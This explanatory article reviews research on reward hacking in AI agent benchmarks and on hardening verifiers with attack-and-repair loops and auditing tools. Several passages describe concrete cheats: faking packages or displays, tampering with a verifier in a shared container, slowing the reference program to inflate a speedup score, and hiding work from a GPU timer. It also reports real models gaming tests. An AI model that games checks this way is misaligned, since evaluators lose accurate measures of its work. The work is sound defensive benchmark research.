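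The 100% figure for the repaired FrontierSWE is less reliable than it looks. The researchers could not obtain the real task environments for the new attack, so they used minimal substitutes. On several tasks, the verifier stopped because of missing files before the new protections had started, so the attack did not test the repairs fairly on those tasks. The shared environment is still a serious weakness.

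SWE-bench Pro's average also combines very different results for Python projects and the rest. The benchmark's repaired version reads the test results outside the agent's container and cuts off the network. BenchJack still passed 171 of the 731 tasks, all of them among the 266 from Python projects. This means 64% of the Python tasks were still open to cheating, compared with none of the other 465.

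The researchers then repeated the cycle of attack and repair on the four benchmarks where the first repairs had worked best. After three rounds, the hack rate was below 10% on all four and zero on WebArena and OSWorld. This is good evidence that repeated attacks and repairs can harden a benchmark whose basic design is sound.

But a low hack rate does not make every task informative. Some OSWorld tasks are impossible, and the agent should say so. The original verifier passed an agent that gave up immediately. The first repair required three other actions before giving up, so BenchJack passed 29 tasks by waiting three times and then giving up. As with the forbidden requests in τ-bench, the verifier could not distinguish an agent that had judged the task impossible from one that had done nothing. To do so, it would have to require the agent to explain why the task was impossible.

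Repairs can also make a verifier too strict. The repaired SWE-bench Verified rejects any submission that changes certain configuration files, although a legitimate bug fix may need to change one. BenchJack's cycle doesn't check for this, whereas the hacker-fixer loop includes a solver to protect legitimate solutions.

### What an exploit does and doesn't prove

An exploit proves that a model could cheat on a task, but not that the models on a leaderboard did. BenchJack reads the benchmark's code before it attacks, while an agent taking the test may see only the task and its working environment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that models might find some of these exploits hard to create in practice.

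BenchJack could pass every task in SWE-bench Verified by cheating. But *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 7.6% of 805 successful attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol on the same benchmark broke a requirement of the task. Even those may not be cheating, because weak tests can miss an honest mistake.

Real agents sometimes exploit benchmarks, though. IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model, had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but it got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the projects' version histories. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. The models exploited these shortcuts at rates ranging from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants detectable exploits in text-based games, as Efroni did in Terminal-Bench tasks. An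 evaluator can't correct a score using the hack rate alone, and needs measurements like these, or transcripts of the actual runs, to judge how much cheating has raised it.

A failed attack is also weak evidence that a benchmark is safe. The zeros for WebArena and OSWorld mean that BenchJack found no working exploit with the model it was using. A stronger model might find one, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 found many more faulty tasks than Sonnet 4 in Rajan's audit of SWE-bench Verified.

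Rajan also found faults that an attacking agent had missed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had up to an hour per task to find an exploit in Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific computing tasks, and found none in the 61 tasks that finished. Rajan then took the correct results for 40 tasks, damaged them in known ways, such as scaling numbers or shuffling rows, and ran the verifiers on them. Five verifiers accepted results they should have rejected. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it accepted a table whose locations were all missing. The attacking agent had finished four of those five tasks without finding the weakness. This check needs no language model, and evaluators could run it on any benchmark with numerical answers.

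BenchJack's code is public, so people could use it to cheat on leaderboards. Wang and colleagues think the benefit to benchmark designers outweighs that risk. Whether it does depends on designers running BenchJack before cheaters do and fixing the flaws it finds, because a published exploit for an unfixed benchmark mainly helps people cheat.

### Tools that look for other faults

BenchJack looks for ways to pass without doing the work, so it would be of little use for finding verifiers that reject good work. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, which looks for this kind of fault. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto Benchmark Audit, which looks for a wider range of faults.

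| Tool | What it examines | What it looks for | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchJack | The benchmark's code and tasks | Ways to score without solving tasks | Near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks |
| BenchGuard | Instructions, reference solutions, verifiers and environments | Contradictions among them | 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench, all confirmed by its authors |
| Auto Benchmark Audit | The same materials, and sometimes records of attempts | Unclear instructions, unsuitable environments and faulty grading | Major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks |
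| TestJack | Individual solutions that passed | Requirements that the solution breaks | 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts rejected |

BenchGuard compares the parts of a task with one another. In one ScienceAgentBench task, the instructions asked for chemical structures in a standard notation, but the verifier checked for drug names, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. Several rounds of human review had missed this, perhaps because each part looks reasonable on its own. In another benchmark, experts had reviewed 50 biology tasks and revised 17 of them to fix 24 issues. Between them, five models running BenchGuard on the 50 tasks found 83.3% of those issues. The audit cost less than $15, so even a small team could afford to run it after every revision.

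Auto Benchmark Audit covered 168 benchmarks. It found major faults in 42.2% of safety and alignment tasks, compared with 14.1% of coding tasks and 13.2% of mathematics tasks. Some of these are probably false alarms. In a check of seven Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, reviewers fully agreed with 8 of its 11 findings. It also missed 7 of the 21 faults that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers had repaired independently.

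When Wang, Bianchi and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and the order of the models changed. The rise suggests that many of these faults were making agents fail, although the tool may also have flagged hard tasks more often than easy ones. The flaws that BenchJack finds raise scores instead, so an evaluator who used only one of the tools could correct one kind of error and make the scores less accurate overall.

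TestJack runs after agents have attempted the tasks. For each solution that passed, a language model lists the task's requirements and writes new tests for any requirement the solution may violate. TestJack keeps a test only if the reference solution passes it. If the agent's solution fails a remaining test, a second model checks that the task required the tested behaviour, so that an agent doesn't fail for making a different but acceptable choice.

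Tests catch far more bad solutions when they are based on actual solutions. On three of the benchmarks, Yao and colleagues wrote extra tests from the task materials alone, and these caught only 13.4% of the solutions that the full audit had rejected. A cheaper version of TestJack, which audits a few solutions per task and reuses the new tests on all the others, caught 72.4% at about 15% of the cost. However, the full audit supported only about half of its rejections.

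Even careful audits can disagree about how many passing solutions are wrong. DeepSWE is a set of programming tasks with tests written to avoid the weaknesses of older benchmarks. TestJack rejected 43.5% of the passing DeepSWE solutions it examined. Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong solutions among 1,344 from five leading models, or 0.9%.

The two audits covered different models and attempts, but most of the gap probably comes from different standards for what counts as wrong. In Rajan's audit, 542 of the solutions, or 40%, behaved differently from the reference on a stated requirement, which is close to TestJack's figure. Two language models then agreed that 47 were wrong, and a stricter review confirmed 12 and left another 15 uncertain. Both audits used language models for the final judgement, so programmers would have to read a sample of the disputed solutions to find out which figure is more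 accurate.

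## The hacker-fixer loop: closing exploits without rejecting honest solutions

In January 2025, the Electronic Arts studio Respawn Entertainment tried to stop players of its shooting game *Apex Legends* from using software to tap strafe, a difficult move that lets a player change direction in mid-air without losing momentum. Electronic Arts' *Transcend the Otherworld in the Astral Anomaly Event* lists the change among the bug fixes, as a buffer "to combat automated movement tech at high frame rates". But the buffer also affected people who did the move by hand. According to Dexerto's *Apex Legends devs quickly revert tap strafing nerf amid wave of backlash*, Respawn reversed the change the next day, saying that the move involved "legitimate skill expression that we intend to preserve". In 2021, "unexpected side effects" had delayed an earlier plan to remove the move, as PC Gamer's *Apex Legends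 tap-strafing nerf has been delayed* reported.

Repairing a benchmark carries the same risk. A check that stops a cheat may also fail an honest solution that nobody foresaw, and agents, unlike players, don't complain when that happens. Verifiers can reject valid work even before anyone hardens them. Terminal-Bench (2026) announced repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. In eight of those tasks, at least one valid approach had too few resources to finish reliably. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports that the repairs raised scores by up to 12 percentage points but barely changed the ranking of 19 agents.

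*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated method for repairing verifiers. One language-model agent attacks the verifier, a second repairs it, and a third checks that an honest solution can still pass before the repair is accepted.

### How many tasks an agent could cheat on

Benchmark maintainers have mostly dealt with exploits after somebody used them. Under the rules in Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity Update*, a judge model reads every passing attempt a developer submits. Any attempt that involved reward hacking scores zero, but later agents can still use the same exploit.

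To find out how common such exploits were, Zhong and colleagues told three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) to pass 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks without solving them. The models could not see the verifiers' code. Some of the 4,848 passing attempts had solved the task honestly despite the instructions, so the researchers used a language model to classify them, and it labelled 75% as cheating. The researchers checked the first 49 affected tasks by hand and found no false alarms. At least one model had cheated successfully on 323 tasks, or 16%.

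*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from October, counts 409 exploitable tasks out of 1,860, or 22%. Both papers count the same 3,632 successful cheats, so the difference presumably comes from how the researchers grouped overlapping tasks. It matters most for Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the first paper counts 13 exploitable tasks out of 89 and the second 47.

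Terminal-Bench 2.0 had already been through one round of attacks. According to *Every Benchmark is Broken*, its makers spent an average of three hours reviewing each task and had an agent try to cheat on every one before release. One round is often not enough because a single task can have several unrelated weaknesses.

In one audited task, a server has to take screenshots at three screen sizes, and the agent must set up a virtual display that supports all three. Some agents faked the required software packages, while others faked the running display or the command that lists the available sizes. If a maintainer checked only that the command was genuine, an agent could still fake the packages or the display.

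### How the loop works

Before the loop starts, the solver gets up to four tries at the original task. If it fails them all, the researchers exclude the task, because a failure after a repair wouldn't show whether the repair had blocked honest solutions.

In each round, the hacker first gets up to three tries at passing the task without doing the work. Before each retry, it receives a summary of what went wrong. If it succeeds, the fixer receives a record of the attack and edits a copy of the verifier to block it. The fixer may change the tests or the environment, but not the instructions. If it decides that the hacker solved the task legitimately, it can leave the verifier unchanged.

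The solver then attempts the task honestly under the new verifier. If it passes, the loop keeps the repair. If it fails, the loop discards the repair and gives the fixer a record of the failure so it can find another way to block the exploit. Without the solver, the fixer could stop every attack by writing a verifier that rejects every solution.

After each successful repair, the hacker has to find a new exploit. The loop ends after ten rounds, or earlier if the hacker fails in all three of its tries. The programming contest site Codeforces has long had a similar process for people, in which users can submit inputs that break solutions that had passed the tests. The site adds every successful input to the final tests.

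### What happened without a solver

In their experiment on KernelBench's GPU tasks, Zhong and colleagues saved money by replacing the solver with a single reference solution. The loop kept a repair if the reference solution still passed afterward.

The fixer's defences disabled the standard function for adding custom graphics code along with the exploits. The task's instructions showed that function in their example, but the reference solution never used it, so it kept passing. By the end, the verifier rejected every honest solution from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, while the original verifier had accepted 98% and 90% of them, respectively.

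The fixer nearly corrected this by itself. In one late round, it tested its work on a solution that used the function, saw the solution fail, and narrowed the defence. The verifier then accepted 94% of Gemini's solutions but only 22% of Opus's, because Opus's solutions tended to use a technique that another defence still blocked. In the following rounds, the fixer undid this correction by copying the broader defence back in from other tasks.

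Finally, the researchers showed the fixer an honest solution that failed and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. Acceptance of honest solutions rose to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Opus, and the known attacks still failed. The published KernelBench results therefore depend on both the loop and this extra repair.

### Reading the verifier and sharing fixes

Zhong and colleagues added two features to help the loop find more exploits with the same model. The first lets the hacker read the verifier's code, which an agent taking the test normally can't see. KernelBench scores a program by dividing the reference program's running time by the new program's. In one task, a hacker that had read this formula slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up its own, and got credit for a 93,862-fold speedup. Hackers used this trick twice when they could read the code and never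 in 49 attempts without it.

The second addition is a shared store of fixes. When a fixer writes a defence that would be useful elsewhere, it adds the defence to the store, and fixers working on other tasks copy it. All 100 KernelBench tasks in the experiment use the same verifier, so a repair to its timer on one task is useful on all of them. The final verifier for the first task contained fixes from 13 other tasks and none from its own. But the shared store also brought back the overly strict defence after the fixer had corrected it.

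### Why KernelBench and Terminal-Bench came out so differently

Gemini 3 Flash was the hacker and fixer on the two benchmarks, and also the solver on Terminal-Bench. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then tried to cheat the resulting verifiers. In some attempts it received a description of a known exploit from public reports, and in others it had no hints. The attack success rate is the share of these attempts that the verifier accepts.

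On KernelBench, this rate fell from 62% to 0% for known exploits and from 76% to 0% without hints. Opus 4.7's rate without hints fell from 61% to 0%. These figures come from one task, which represents the others because they all use the same verifier. With no successes in 49 attempts per model, the true rate without hints could still be as high as 6%.

On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the rate fell from 50% to 39% for known exploits and from 39% to 17% without hints. The verifiers also accepted fewer of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts, 65% instead of 76%. In a task that involved debugging a statistical program, the fixer added a check of the program's intermediate calculations. The check caught agents that faked the result but also failed some that had changed the method in a reasonable way. The solver had shown only that at least one honest solution could pass.

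The next table shows what each addition contributed, with Gemini 3.1 Pro making all the attempts. The table's unhardened Terminal-Bench figures combine several runs, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Version of the loop | KernelBench, known exploits | KernelBench, no hints | Terminal-Bench, known exploits | Terminal-Bench, no hints | Terminal-Bench, honest attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
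| No hardening | 62% | 76% | 51.6% | 42.3% | 79.2% |
| Neither addition | 52% | 20% | – | – | – |
| Shared fixes only | 6% | 0% | 56.2% | 22.3% | 77.0% |
| Verifier access only | 2% | 0% | 45.9% | 24.0% | 72.6% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 39.5% | 16.9% | 64.8% |

On KernelBench, either addition alone was almost enough. On Terminal-Bench, shared fixes alone did nothing to stop known exploits and may have made them slightly easier. The researchers suspect that a hacker without access to the code never tried such attacks, so the fixer didn't defend against them and added new parts that they could exploit.

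The gap between the benchmarks is partly due to KernelBench having a single verifier, so the attacks and repairs from 100 tasks all applied to the same program. Terminal-Bench tasks share some standard test code, but each has its own checks, so a fix for one task often doesn't help with another.

The known exploits also differed. All eight for Terminal-Bench tamper with software the verifier needs to run. Better tests could not help much because the agent and the verifier shared a container, the same isolation failure that BenchJack exploited on several benchmarks. The most effective of the eight still worked in 73% of attempts after hardening, down from 87%.

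A few tasks cannot be fixed with this method. In one, the agent must erase a file so thoroughly that nobody could recover it. From inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so no verifier running there can check whether the agent did the work.

### Separating the verifier first

The October follow-up begins by moving the verifier out of the agent's reach. A program runs the reference solution, records the files that solution creates or changes, and lists the files the verifier will need. After an agent finishes, only the listed files go into a fresh container, where the verifier examines them. Terminal-Bench 3.0 also uses separate containers, and it keeps each agent's files so that maintainers can regrade them after changing a verifier.

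Separation limits what the verifier can check. Harbor is a framework for running such tasks, and its developers warn that the verifier can access copied files but not running processes. In the virtual display task, for example, the verifier would have to start the display itself from the agent's files.

The loop then runs for up to 15 rounds, and the fixer can change the list of files as well as the tests. Each repair has to pass three checks:

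- A language model reviews the repair and rejects it if it weakens a meaningful test or changes what counts as finishing the task.
- The new verifier has to accept every honest solution in a stored collection.
- A solver that has seen neither the reference solution nor the verifier has to pass.

The third check catches problems that stored solutions can miss. In one task, the agent had to write a program that classifies images, and a repair shortened the list of files. All 11 stored solutions still passed, but the new solver failed because it had put part of its program in a file that was no longer on the list. The fixer put the file back on the list and kept the rest of its defence.

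Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, to harden 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, then had three stronger models attack them. The table shows the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that passed.

| Type of attempt | Original tasks | After separation | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 93% | 94% | 91% |
| Cheating without hints | 70% | 30% | 12% |
| Cheating with known exploits | 95% | 18% | 5% |
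| Cheating after reading the verifier | 99% | 96% | 63% |

Most of the protection against known exploits came from separation. When the researchers ran the loop without it, known exploits still succeeded in 82% of attempts. This supports the explanation for the weak June result, since those Terminal-Bench verifiers shared a container with the agent.

The loop provided most of the protection against attackers who could read the verifier, but it needed many rounds. Opus 5's attack success rate in that condition was 77% after two rounds, 67% after ten and 63% after fifteen. When Zeng and colleagues instead collected up to 15 attacks on each separated task and repaired it once, with the same checks on the repair, the rate was 83%. That method cost about a sixth as much, so some of the loop's advantage may come from the extra computing rather than from repeating the attacks.

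The checks protected honest work much better than the June version had. Without any of them, the final verifiers stopped slightly more attacks but accepted only 71% of Opus 5's honest attempts, so a low attack success rate is not enough to recommend a verifier. The checks did less well on SETA, a large set of automatically generated command-line tasks, where the share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts that passed fell from 92.5% to 84.5%.

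### Whether the repairs will hold against newer models

Zeng and colleagues aim for what they call weak-to-strong hardening, in which a weaker model prepares a verifier to withstand a stronger one. The results without hints show that this can work, at least partly, since Luna's repairs reduced successful attacks by all three stronger models. Access to the verifier's code seems to have made up for some of Luna's weakness. Opus 5's final success rate without hints was 12% when the hacker in the loop had that access and 26% when it didn't.

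But these tests pitted today's small models against today's large ones. Luna and one of the attackers, GPT-5.6 Sol, belong to the same family. Zhong and colleagues point out that models of the same generation, trained on similar data, tend to find the same exploits. The loop is therefore well suited to defending against current models, but its success against them is weak evidence about the next generation, as the jump between two Claude models in Rajan's audit of SWE-bench Verified suggests.

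The attacks by models that had read the verifier's code may better indicate what future models could do. A more capable model could work out what a verifier probably checks without seeing it, and an agent with internet access might find the code, because Terminal-Bench publishes its tasks. With access to the code, the three attackers still succeeded in 40% to 63% of attempts on the hardened Terminal-Bench tasks. On KernelBench, they succeeded in 44% to 81% of attempts with the code and almost never without it.

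The loop labels a task "robust" when the hacker runs out of tries, so the label depends on the hacker and is weak evidence that the task can't be exploited. In one KernelBench task, the loop blocked five exploits in a row, the next three attacks failed, and the task received the label. Opus 5 then cheated by running the calculation on the CPU, where the GPU timer didn't count it.

A verifier hardened by a weaker model is therefore worth using, but evaluators shouldn't assume it will withstand a new model until that model, or one of similar ability, has attacked it. Repeating the process is affordable. Zeng and colleagues recorded API costs of about $1.45 per Terminal-Bench task and $4.42 per KernelBench task, though these figures leave out some of the calls to judge models. Each further repair also creates a new version of the benchmark, which makes results harder to compare across versions,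 as any patch does.

### What to report about the exploits that remain

An evaluator who publishes a hardened benchmark could state which models attacked it, how many tries they had, and whether they could read the verifier. For the October version of Terminal-Bench, the evaluator could report that Opus 5, with three tries per task, cheated successfully at least once on 18 of the 102 tasks without hints and on 73 after reading the verifier. Counting every task with at least one success in three tries gives higher figures than the rate per attempt, but it is more useful for judging how much of the benchmark is still open to cheating.

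Even the 84 tasks without a successful unhinted attack may not be safe, because an exploit that works in 30% of attempts has a 34% chance of failing three times in a row. The 102 tasks are ones that Luna could both solve and hack, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common exploits are in other benchmarks.

Reports should give the share of honest attempts that pass alongside the attack results, for both the old and new verifiers and for more than one model. On KernelBench, reporting only Gemini's 94% pass rate in the late round would have hidden that the same verifier rejected most of Opus's honest attempts.

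When evaluators score a new agent, they could also use the list of open tasks to read the transcript of every pass on those tasks and report the agent's score with and without those tasks. If the two scores are close, the known exploits probably made little difference. The details of each exploit can go to the benchmark's maintainers first. No benchmark appears to report all of this yet, although Terminal-Bench's maintainers have adopted an earlier version of the loop to look for exploits in their tasks.
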